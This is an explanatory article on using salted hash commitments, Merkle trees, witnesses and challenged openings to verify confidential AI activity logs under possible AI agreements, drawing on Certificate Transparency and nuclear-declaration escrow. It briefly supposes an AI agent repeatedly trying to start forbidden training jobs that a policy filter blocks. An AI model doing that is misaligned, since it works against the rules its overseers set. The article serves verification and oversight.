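# Hash commitments and challenged disclosure for confidential AI activity logs

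## What is a committed log, and why would an AI agreement need one?

A committed log is a record of activity whose owner keeps the contents secret but publishes, soon after the activity happens, a short number computed from them. Nobody should be able to work out the contents from the number alone. If the owner later produces the record with even one character changed, anyone who kept the number can detect the change. Cryptographers have used this technique for decades, for instance in sealed-bid auctions. In design papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed using it to check compliance with AI agreements, such as one that limits automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. As of early December 2026, no publicly announced AI agreement requires such a log.

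The prover is the party whose AI activity is being checked and who holds the records, such as an AI company or a state responsible for its companies. The verifier, perhaps a treaty body or a rival state, checks whether the prover complies with the agreement.

### What each side fears

Restrictions on research are hard to verify without records, just by counting chips and adding up computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common data-center chip. In a facility with tens of thousands of chips, an experiment of that size would barely change the total. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the same institute, also rejects totals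 as too coarse and calls for evidence on each workload.

So the verifier wants to know what particular jobs and agents did. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using software tools. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring software closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

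The prover has good reasons to refuse. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that states worry rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies worry about losing the insights behind their commercial lead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Customer data also run through the same machines. An inspector who came only to check a training run could learn how fast a state can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

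Cankaya's draft assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and that the verifier is another such pact trying to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. This is a worst case, but friendlier parties face a milder version of the same conflict. When OpenAI let the assessor Apollo Research into its laboratory in November 2026, the terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allowed OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding was unfavorable. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

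### Two sample records

Scher's examples of what a developer might have to record include meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads. Each record in the log is called an entry, and the two entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry 20,391: agent action | Entry 20,417: compute job |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2027, 01:52 UTC | 14 March 2027, 02:10 UTC |
| Actor | Agent R-12, running model M-4 | Agent R-12, running model M-4 |
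| Action | Edited the file optimizer.py | Ran the program train.py |
| Detail | Replaced 11 lines that set the learning rate | 64 chips for 6.5 hours (416 chip-hours) |
| Stated purpose | Fix unstable training | Fine-tune support model for an insurance customer |
| Result | File saved, tests passed | New model version S-9 stored |

On its own, the job looks like routine product work. To tell whether it was restricted research, the verifier needs to read the eleven lines in the other entry, which set how large a step the model takes at each round of training. If they contain a new training method rather than a standard recipe, the "support model" was a test bed for that method. But those lines are also what the developer would least like a competitor to read, and it may have a legal reason for keeping them secret.

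Entries can also be much cruder than these. Cankaya proposes placing a network tap, which copies and hashes passing traffic, on the data center's cables. Each entry is then an arbitrary slice of traffic, and the prover supplies a manifest labeling the contents of each slice.

### Hashes and sealed predictions

A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and a slightly different input gives one that looks unrelated. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second. There is no known shortcut for recovering an unknown input from its hash, so an attacker has to guess inputs and hash each one.

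A commitment works like a prediction in a sealed envelope. Suppose an analyst wants credit if she predicts an election correctly, but doesn't want her rivals to know her prediction before the vote. She writes it down, seals it in an envelope and gives the envelope to a rival. She can no longer change the prediction, a property cryptographers call binding. The rival also cannot read it through the envelope, which cryptographers call hiding.

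A hash can replace the envelope. Write H for the hash function, m for the prediction and r for a secret random number known as a salt. The analyst publishes

c = H(r, m)

and after the election reveals m and r. Anyone can then hash the pair and compare the result with c. The scheme is binding if she cannot find another prediction m′, with any salt r′, that gives the same c. It is hiding if c tells a reader nothing about which m she chose. The salt serves the second property, because a rival could otherwise hash every plausible election result and look for a match.

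Binding depends on how much computation it takes to find two predictions with the same hash. The analyst chooses both texts, so she could search for such a pair in advance, which is easier than matching a hash somebody else has fixed. For a 256-bit hash function without weaknesses, the search would still take on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is more than anyone can make.

A mathematical shortcut would change the figure, and AI systems have started to look for such shortcuts in cryptography. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The report concerns encryption, not hash functions, but the drafters of an agreement meant to last for years would still be wise to include a procedure for replacing the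 hash function.

The envelope also has an obvious limit: a sealed prediction can be wrong, and a committed entry can be false from the start.

### The cycle in five steps

Applied to the sample entries, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Record. Agent R-12 edits the file, and the prover's software writes entry 20,391. Entry 20,417 follows when the job ends. Both stay on the prover's machines.
2. Commit. The software gives each entry its own salt and hashes the two together. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, can then combine a whole day's entries into one top value, the root.
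3. Publish. At an agreed time, say midnight, the prover sends the root to the verifier, who stores it with the date.
4. Challenge. Weeks or years later the verifier demands entry 20,391. The agreement would limit how many such demands the verifier can make in a period, and that limit is the quota.
5. Open. The prover produces the entry, its salt and an inclusion proof, the few hashes that link the entry to the root. The verifier's equipment recomputes the root and compares it with the stored one.

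If the two roots match, the verifier knows it has the entry as it stood at midnight on 14 March. No one considers whether the eleven lines broke the rules until that is established. If the prover cannot find the entry, or produces one that does not match its hash, Cankaya counts the challenge as failed outright.

An entry can be opened without a foreign inspector reading it. In Cankaya's design, the plaintext goes into an auditing environment, an isolated computer system inside the prover's facility, which releases only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. Harack describes a variant with a neutral data center that both sides oversee.

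Harack describes private computation techniques that let one party run agreed code on its secret data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. Such a proof is worth little if the first party secretly used a doctored copy of the data. The hash committed earlier lets the verifier's equipment check that the data under examination are the ones from the original computation.

### Why commit before anyone asks

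If the prover handed over all its records, the verifier and its intelligence services could search them freely, and the prover could never take the data back. Daley warns that a monitored state has to consider what an adversary may infer from stored data with future analytic tools, and that even a series of aggregate reports can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A daily root leaks far less, since it need not reveal even how many entries it covers.

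At the other extreme, the prover keeps its records on its own premises and hands some over when asked. States already do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention, declaring relevant activities and giving inspectors access to facility records. Scher thinks a similar duty for AI developers would be easier to introduce than resident auditors but would provide weaker evidence.

If the developer doesn't have to commit to its records until the verifier requests them, it can learn from the request which ones to alter. Suppose that in June an informant tells the verifier about a new training method that the developer tried in mid-March, and the verifier asks for that week's records. The developer replaces the eleven lines with a textbook recipe, adjusts whatever else refers to them and delivers a consistent file, and the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

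The verifier holds a root from 14 March, and the edited entry no longer matches it. To avoid detection, the developer would have had to falsify the entry that day, before it knew what the informant would say or which week the verifier would ask about. Cankaya adds that the verifier can recheck old records with newer screening software, so false entries must also get past programs that didn't exist when they were written. A determined cheater can still write false entries from the first day, but early commitment forces it to do so without knowing what evidence or checks will come later, and to keep those entries consistent with everything it has already committed to.

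This benefit depends on how soon the developer publishes its roots. If it could publish them once a year, it would have up to a year to alter or delete entries before committing to them. The main burden of committing early is storage, because the prover must keep every entry and salt, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier may still request them.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

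The proposals have not been implemented. Scher's catalog of 28 candidate mechanisms for verifying research restrictions includes a cryptographically signed ledger for later audit, but only as a variant of ordinary recordkeeping. That ledger covers software code, so logging agent sessions and compute jobs in the same way would extend the idea. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-center computation introduced today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed in weeks or months with off-the-shelf parts, but presents the design as a draft for others to find flaws in.

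Diplomacy has not reached this level of detail. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), requires anyone to keep or disclose records. Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

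Britain may come closer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists independent verification of AI development among his principles. The United States is the obvious difficulty, because Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports.

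In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the missing "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the weeks that followed. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These arrangements let outsiders examine a company from within, with its consent, whereas a rival could check a committed log years later.

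One current proposal would create a direct use for such a log. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. One option, according to Axios, is to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. To check compliance, an inspector would need to know which model each agent was running on a given day and what work it was doing, as recorded in entry 20,391.

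## How is a log committed, and how is one entry opened?

A Merkle tree lets the prover commit to a day's log by publishing one hash, then open any entry for an inspector without revealing the others. Each opened entry comes with a proof of a few hundred bytes. If the prover instead hashed the whole log at once, the inspector would need the whole log to check any entry. Publishing a separate hash for every entry would also allow entries to be opened individually, but a log of a million entries would require about 32 megabytes of published hashes.

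The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a document signed by a company called a certificate authority. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for a site to someone who doesn't own it. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates into public logs, where site owners can spot any they didn't request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the first version as RFC 6962 in June 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines the second, RFC 9162, and notes that the same method could log any binary data. The tree described here is the one in RFC 9162, with a salt added because a developer's records, unlike certificates, are not public.

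### Building the tree

To commit to a day's log, the prover's software does four things.

1. It writes each entry in a fixed encoding, so that the same record always produces the same bytes.
2. It turns each entry into a leaf: leaf = H(0x00, salt, entry).
3. It combines neighboring hashes in pairs, level by level, until only the root remains: node = H(0x01, left, right).
4. It signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, and sends the signed statement to the verifier.

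Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one, and the commas mean that the software joins the parts in order before hashing them. The salt, which keeps outsiders from guessing the entry, should have a fixed length, such as 32 bytes. Otherwise the prover could later move the boundary between salt and entry and claim that some of the salt belonged to the entry.

An honest prover can fail a challenge if a record's encoding changes between commitment and opening. Software often stores records as JSON, a text format in which {"chips":64,"hours":6.5} and {"hours":6.5,"chips":64} mean the same thing but have different hashes. If the developer commits to the first version and its database exports the second two years later, the opening fails. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026), a draft format for records of AI agents, avoids this by requiring canonical JSON, a published convention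 that fixes the order of the fields and removes optional spaces.

The pairing rule also has to work when the number of entries is not a power of two. Laurie and colleagues split the list so that the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total. Seven entries divide into four and three, and the three divide into two and one. The count therefore determines the tree's shape, which is one reason to sign the count along with the root. The verifier can also see from the count how busy the prover was. A prover who wants to hide that can pad the tree with empty, salted entries to the same agreed size every day.

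A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature is evidence against the prover if it later denies having sent a particular root.

### Four entries by hand

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute on paper, so this example uses a toy function that anyone can check with a calculator:

T(p, x, y) = the last three digits of 301p + 37x + 59y

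The first number, p, is 0 for a leaf and 1 for a node. Suppose the log holds four compute jobs and each entry records only the job's chip-hours: 120, 48, 416 and 9. The salts are 271, 604, 835 and 158.

| Value | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 37 × 271 + 59 × 120 = 17,107 | 107 |
| Leaf 2 | 37 × 604 + 59 × 48 = 25,180 | 180 |
| Leaf 3 | 37 × 835 + 59 × 416 = 55,439 | 439 |
| Leaf 4 | 37 × 158 + 59 × 9 = 6,377 | 377 |
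| Node over leaves 1 and 2 | 301 + 37 × 107 + 59 × 180 = 14,880 | 880 |
| Node over leaves 3 and 4 | 301 + 37 × 439 + 59 × 377 = 38,787 | 787 |
| Root | 301 + 37 × 880 + 59 × 787 = 79,294 | 294 |

The prover signs and publishes the root, 294, with the number of entries (four) and the time. Later the verifier challenges entry 3. The prover sends the entry (416), its salt (835) and an inclusion proof of two hashes, 377 (leaf 4) and 880 (the node over leaves 1 and 2). The verifier computes leaf 3 from the entry and salt and gets 439. Combining 439 with 377 gives 787, and combining 880 with 787 gives 294, which matches the published root. The verifier learns nothing about the other three jobs except their hashes.

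Suppose the prover wants to falsely claim that the job used 41 chip-hours. With the same salt and proof, the leaf becomes 314, the node above it 162 and the root 419, so the opening fails. But with the toy function, the prover can claim that the salt was 460, which makes the leaf 439 again, so everything above it matches. A real hash function must make such a substitute salt impossible to find in practice.

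The verifier must also work out for itself which hash goes on the left at each step. Counting from zero, entry 3 has position 2, or 10 in binary. Reading the digits from the right, 0 means that the hash computed so far goes on the left and 1 means that it goes on the right. If the verifier let the prover choose the sides, the prover could answer a request for entry 3 with a different, harmless entry and a valid proof.

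An inclusion proof grows slowly with the log. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels above its leaves, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The verifier computes 21 hashes to check it. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. The prover must compute 2,097,151 hashes to build the tree, but an ordinary computer can do that in seconds if the entries are short.

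### Why leaves and nodes need different prefixes

Without the first byte, a node would be indistinguishable from a leaf. Both would be hashes of two things written one after the other.

In the toy example, dropping the 301 prefix makes the node over leaves 3 and 4 equal to 37 × 439 + 59 × 377 = 38,486, which reduces to 486. A leaf with the salt 439 and the entry 377 also hashes to 486. The prover could therefore present the four-entry log as a two-entry log and "open" a job of 377 chip-hours that never took place, and no one could detect this from the hashes. With the prefix, the node is 787 and the false leaf is still 486, so the two no longer match.

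With SHA-256 the false entry would consist of 32 random-looking bytes. It would be obviously wrong as a job record, but it could pass for a short slice of encrypted traffic, which is what Cankaya's network tap would log. The signed count offers a second defense, because a tree presented with two entries would not match a signed count of four, but this works only if every verifier's software checks the count. Laurie and colleagues require the prefixes for this reason, and the Certificate Transparency code documented on pkg.go.dev (2025) defines them as constants.

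### When the log grows

An AI activity log gains entries over time, so the verifier also needs to know that today's root still covers yesterday's records, unchanged. Certificate Transparency keeps one growing tree and uses consistency proofs. Each proof is a short list of hashes from which the verifier can compute both the old root and the new one.

Suppose two more jobs join the toy log, and the node over their leaves is 531. The new root is T(1, 294, 531) = 508. The old root is a node in the new tree, so the consistency proof is the single hash 531. The verifier combines its stored 294 with 531 and gets 508. If the prover had changed entry 3, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to 294, and with a real hash function the prover could not find another value that combines with 294 to give the new root.

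The proof is slightly more complicated when the old log's size was not a power of two. Laurie and colleagues work through a log that grows from three entries to seven. The old root covered a pair of leaves and a single leaf, which is paired with a new leaf in the new tree. The proof contains four hashes. The verifier rebuilds the old root from two of them and the new root from all four. In general, the proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels, so for 1,048,576 entries it is at most 672 bytes.

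A prover that closes its tree every midnight and starts a new one can do something simpler. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, a 2019 design for nuclear declarations, have each signed commitment cover a hash of the previous one. For an AI log, the statement sent on day t would be

Sₜ = Sign(rootₜ, countₜ, timeₜ, H(Sₜ₋₁))

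The statement for 15 March then fixes the one for 14 March, which fixes the one before it, back to the first day of the agreement. If the prover swaps or drops a day, every later statement stops matching. Daily trees also make it easier to replace a hash function that has become unsafe. Laurie and colleagues don't allow a log to change its hash function during its lifetime, so its operator has to freeze the log and start a new one. With daily trees, the prover can use a new function for the next day's tree, though old trees still depend on the old function.

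When the verifier receives a root, it knows that the commitment existed by that date, but the prover may have computed it much earlier, for instance by hashing three months of harmless entries in advance and releasing one root each night. Philippe and colleagues counter this with a freshness number, a random number from an outside party that the prover must include in what it hashes. If the number first appeared at midnight on 13 March and the verifier received the root 24 hours later, the prover must have computed the root in between. In the nuclear design, the inspectors supply the number. If several verifiers depend on it, a public randomness beacon would be better, since no one would have to trust that the inspectors hadn't given the number to the prover early.

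Adding the day's number is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because a prover with a stock of prewritten false entries could add the number and hash them all in seconds. But if the number goes into every leaf, the prover must at least have the full text of every entry that day, and cannot reuse hashes whose originals it has deleted.

Such a log is expensive to run at scale. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, describes the logs run by Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority. Six months of entries took up 7 to 10 terabytes, annual cloud costs approached seven figures, and a test log failed when its database hit a size limit. Let's Encrypt therefore moved to logs that store the same Merkle tree as static files, and scheduled its old logs to close in February 2026. A confidential log would avoid much of this expense, which came from outsiders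 reading the whole log.

Operators of the older logs could accept a certificate at once and promise to add it to the tree later, conventionally within 24 hours. Aas reports that important logs missed this deadline several times. Browsers can stop trusting a log that is late. An AI agreement would need its own rule for late roots, such as one due at midnight that arrives at six in the morning. The rule would have to distinguish a server crash from a developer's delay to edit the log.

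### Different roots for different verifiers

All these proofs are checked against the root that a particular verifier holds. A prover that reports to both a treaty body and a rival state could keep two logs for 14 March, each written to fit what its verifier already knows, and send each verifier a different root. Cryptographers call this a split view. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency check indefinitely.

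The two verifiers can detect this by comparing their signed statements for 14 March. If the roots differ, they have proof of misconduct that they can show to anybody, because only the prover could have signed both statements. Publishing each root, say on a public website that several parties archive, has the same effect.

Independent parties called witnesses can make this comparison routinely as they follow the log and countersign its roots. In 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), another draft format for AI agents, the witness fetches the newest root, checks the signature, checks a consistency proof against the last root it saw itself, countersigns, and publishes the countersignature somewhere the log's operator cannot write. The witness needs only hashes and signatures, so a foreign government could do the job without seeing any entries. A witness's first countersignature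 deserves little weight because the witness has no earlier root to compare with. It can confirm only that the operator signed this root, which would also be true if the log had been rewritten.

One witness could collude with the prover, so the specification *tlog cosignature* has users wait for a quorum of countersignatures before they trust an inclusion proof. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, any two quorums share at least three members, so the prover would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting roots approved. If the quorum were only two, the prover could show one root to two witnesses and a conflicting root to two others, and all four would sign in good faith. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, describes the same failure when two users trust entirely different witnesses. That could happen in an AI agreement if each bloc accepted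 only its own witnesses.

Certificate Transparency has not solved this problem in practice. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can evade their audits by showing different clients different trees. They do not define how clients should exchange roots, a process known as gossip. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardized or deployed the proposed gossip schemes. Browsers instead require each certificate to appear in several logs, typically two, which the certificate authority chooses. Kong and colleagues built a prototype in which 32 monitors jointly confirm what the logs contain, even if up to eight of the monitors are dishonest. The log operator IPng Networks offers public witnesses but labels them "testing" and "staging" (*Certificate Transparency*).

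Comparing records would be easier under an AI agreement than on the web. The web has an enormous number of browsers, and a browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user visited. A treaty might have a dozen verifiers, each receiving one root a day, and they could compare the roots by phone. Secure facilities that allow no outgoing messages are harder. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) proposes a record format for machines that cannot reach an outside witness, including those whose owners forbid outbound contact. A military cluster might well fall into this category, and its roots would have to leave the building some other way, perhaps on paper with an inspector.

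### Opening one field

Opening a whole entry often reveals more than an inspector needs to see. For example, an inspector can find out which model agent R-12 was running at 01:52 on 14 March from the "Actor" field of entry 20,391 alone, without seeing the eleven changed lines under "Detail".

The prover can allow for this by committing to the fields separately before it commits to the entry. The simplest way is to leave the sensitive part out of the entry and put its hash there instead:

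inner = H(salt₂, eleven lines)

entry = (time, actor, action, inner)

leaf = H(0x00, salt₁, entry)

When the verifier challenges the entry, the prover hands over the time, actor and action in plain text, along with the inner hash. The verifier can recompute the leaf and the root from these. If the visible fields look suspicious, the verifier can demand the second stage, in which the prover must produce the eleven lines and the salt that match the inner hash.

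Each entry can itself be a small Merkle tree with one leaf per field, so that the prover can open one field without revealing the others. The sample entries have six fields, so opening one field takes at most three extra hashes, or 96 bytes. Each field needs its own salt, since a value like "64 chips" is easy to guess. The hash should also include the field's name, so that the prover can't answer a question about a job's stated purpose with the text of its result.

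The developer has to separate each entry into fields before committing to it. If it hashes the entry as a single block, it cannot later prove one field using hashes alone without showing the rest. The drafters of an agreement would therefore need to anticipate which questions inspectors will ask.

### The nuclear declaration that came first

Arms-control researchers worked out most of this for declarations of nuclear weapons. Negotiators usually want a state to declare its weapons early so that inspectors have something to check, but the state fears that the declaration will serve as a target list if the talks collapse. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography might help. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe proposed that nuclear states commit to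 their warhead numbers, types and locations long before they were willing to publish them. Years later, a state could use these commitments to help prove the history of a particular warhead. Inspectors could also ask for selected entries in plain text and compare them with what they found at a site.

Two years later Philippe and colleagues applied the idea to North Korea. The United States had asked for a full account of the country's weapons, facilities and nuclear material, which to Pyongyang would have been a map for a preventive attack. Under their scheme, North Korean diplomats could bring a single hash of 256 or 512 bits to the first meeting on a piece of paper. The hash would commit them to a complete declaration, and they would reveal its contents site by site as the negotiations advanced.

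Each location's coordinates determine its leaf in the tree. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country between latitudes 37.5° and 43.5° north and longitudes 124° and 131° east, with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, spaced roughly a mile apart. Each coordinate takes nine binary digits, and the two together form an 18-digit key. Starting from the root, each digit selects the left or right branch, so the key leads to the only leaf that can hold the record for that location.

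The expected number of real sites was about 100 to 200. Every grid point without a site also gets a leaf, containing a commitment to the statement that nothing is there. Until it is opened, an empty leaf looks like any other, so the tree reveals neither the number of sites nor their positions. Opening one point takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes with a 256-bit hash function.

Each site record has two levels. The outer level holds the host's random salt and the inspectors' freshness number. It also gives the facility's type, coordinates and status in plain text, and ends with the hash of the inner level. The inner level lists the warheads and missiles, the quantities of uranium and plutonium, and their isotopic composition. North Korea could reveal a storage site's existence at one stage of the talks and its contents later, for example just before inspectors arrive.

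Because each site has a fixed position, the scheme lets one state challenge another about a single location, which an ordinary list does not. Suppose American satellites detect suspicious activity at a place North Korea has not yet disclosed. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea opens that one leaf. If the leaf contains a site, North Korea did declare it, and both sides can schedule an inspection to check the details. If the leaf records no site, North Korea cannot add one after the challenge and has to accept a special inspection to show that the activity was harmless. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives the state a reason to declare everything at the start.

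North Korea would first stop producing weapons material and promise not to move weapons between sites. Inspectors would then compare the opened records with what they found and tag the items. Each successful visit would add confidence in the unopened part of the declaration, especially if the United States could pick sites at random, though North Korea might prefer to choose the order. The 2019 article proposes this design and illustrates it with the record of a hypothetical storage site, but does not report a trial with real inspectors.

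It also suggests how two sides that distrust each other's mathematics could agree on a hash function. Each proposes one, and they combine the two so that the result stays secure as long as either function does.

An AI log arranged by time lacks the North Korean tree's most useful property. If an informant claims that a machine ran a forbidden experiment at 2 a.m., the verifier has no particular leaf to ask for, and the prover cannot show that no such entry exists without opening many others. The prover could instead arrange the log by machine and hour. Ten thousand machines over one day make 240,000 leaves, which fit into a tree of the same 18 levels. Each leaf would hold either the commitment to what the machine did in that hour or a statement that it was idle. The verifier could then name the machine and the hour, and the prover could give only the answer it had committed to. This would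 work only if the verifier could find out which machines exist.

### Drafts for AI agent logs

Several Internet-Drafts (working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF) applied these techniques to AI agents in 2026. Most are meant for ordinary business purposes, such as showing a customer or regulator what an agent did.

Log designs differ in how well they would suit challenges. The 1F916 Protocol Project builds the Certificate Transparency tree over each agent's events and signs a new root every five minutes. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, also adopts the structure of RFC 9162. Others use a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies JSON records linked in this way, and Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, calls such a chain a simplified, linear variant of Certificate Transparency's log. A chain is easy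 to write and detects tampering as well as a tree does, but it is poorly suited to opening one old entry because the verifier has to follow the links from that entry to the latest published hash. In a log of a million entries, that can take hundreds of thousands of steps, while a tree needs 20.

G gives each tool call its own hash and publishes one root for an agent's entire run, but the verifier checks that root by recomputing it from all the run's files. The record also includes calls that the agent attempted but a policy filter blocked. An inspector would want to know about an agent that keeps trying to start forbidden training jobs, even if none of them runs. G states that the protocol provides no confidentiality, and neither G nor the 1F916 Protocol Project adds a salt. A treaty would need to change both formats before a developer could safely publish the hashes of short secret records.

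The drafts also assume that the parties trust each other more than they would under an AI agreement. In Hood's design, the platform that governs the agent signs the records, so the agent cannot forge them. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator issues them. Either arrangement helps a company that worries about its own agents. Under an AI agreement, however, the company is the prover and may control the agent, the platform and the signing keys.

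The 1F916 Protocol Project, whose registry serves more than 600 agents, reports the most practical experience. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which the checking software verified a signature with a key supplied by the file under test, so a forger could have sent a false log with a matching false key. The project then found that in logs of more than 2³² entries (about 4.3 billion), an arithmetic shortcut let an attacker forge inclusion and consistency proofs with almost no effort. In each case the hash function was sound and the fault was in the checking software. Nobody outside the project had yet rebuilt that software from the written specification alone, which is the project's own test for a first finished version.

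None of these formats is an internet standard. Hood's draft and the 1F916 Protocol Project's draft are independent submissions, a route outside the IETF's standards process. The IETF's tracker lists *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) as an individual draft, although its authors work at Ericsson and Fraunhofer. The other drafts have an author's or project's name in their file names, whereas a draft adopted by an IETF working group would have "ietf". Sharif's draft is labeled "Standards Track", but that label records only what its author intends.

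An Internet-Draft expires after at most six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF asks readers to cite one only as work in progress. The versions by Stone, G, Emirdag and Hood had passed their stated expiry dates by early December 2026.

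## Can a secret entry be guessed from its hash?

A secret entry can be guessed from its hash if the entry is predictable and the prover hashed it without a secret salt. Anyone can then hash a list of plausible entries and look for a match, which cryptographers call a dictionary attack. The attack takes a fraction of a second against a short record of a compute job, and text written by an AI system is easier to guess than it looks.

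### Guessing a job record

Suppose the developer reduces its job records to six standard fields and hashes each record without a salt. The verifier must know the format to check openings, and it can misuse that knowledge in four steps.

1. List the values that each field could take.
2. Write out every combination in the agreed encoding.
3. Hash each combination.
4. Compare the results with the hash of the secret entry.

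| Field | Possible values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 50 | 50 |
| Job type | 8 | 400 |
| Model | 40 | 16,000 |
| Cluster size | 12 | 192,000 |
| Start hour | 24 | 4,608,000 |
| Outcome | 3 | 13,824,000 |

At a billion hashes a second, which a single graphics card can exceed, hashing the whole list takes about 14 milliseconds. A match reveals exactly what the job was. Recording the start time to the minute makes the list 60 times longer, but the search still takes less than a second. Secret code names for projects would slow the search at first, but the verifier learns more of them with every entry the developer opens.

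Entropy measures, in bits, how many guesses such a search needs, and each extra bit doubles the number. An entry with b bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one picked from 2ᵇ equally likely candidates. The job record has log₂ 13,824,000, or about 23.7, bits. Philippe and colleagues state that in their nuclear design, nobody can feasibly find the message behind a hash, provided the message comes from a random distribution with high entropy.

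In practice, candidates are rarely equally likely, and an attacker tries the most likely ones first. The usual formula for entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, averages over all candidates, so the result can be high even when one candidate is easy to guess. For example, an hourly record might read "idle" half the time and otherwise contain a random 128-bit number. Its entropy is 65 bits, which sounds fairly safe, but an attacker who guesses "idle" is right half the time. Log designers should therefore worry about the most predictable entries.

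### Taxis, surnames and phone numbers

If an entry has few enough possible values, someone can recover it from its unsalted hash by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. New York officials released records of 173 million taxi trips in which they had replaced each driver's license number and each cab's medallion number with its unsalted hash. In 2014 the software developer Vijay Pandurangan easily recovered the original numbers, according to Help Net Security's *Improperly anonymized taxi logs reveal drivers’ identity, movements*. There were about 3 million possible license numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers, and an LSE blog post reports that hashing all 22 million took less than two minutes.

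The city had used MD5, an old hash function with known weaknesses. Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, sets that aside and blames the missing salts. Without salts, a modern function would have failed in the same way. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a report on how the Australian Bureau of Statistics could encode people's names, describes a demonstration at the bureau with SHA-256. A volunteer's name was hashed, and the presenters then hashed names from an Australian directory until one gave the same result. Fewer than 400,000 surnames are in use in Australia, so hashing all of them takes seconds.

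Phone numbers can also be guessed from their hashes. Some messaging apps, including Signal, sent their users' contacts to a server as hashed phone numbers. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues studied how to reverse such hashes in *All the Numbers are US* (2020) and designed a better lookup table for inputs that are not equally likely. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that hashing personal information does not make it anonymous (DLA Piper, *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data*, 2024). A developer that published unsalted hashes of records naming its customers could therefore create a privacy problem in its own country as well as leak information to a rival.

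### How much AI output can an attacker guess?

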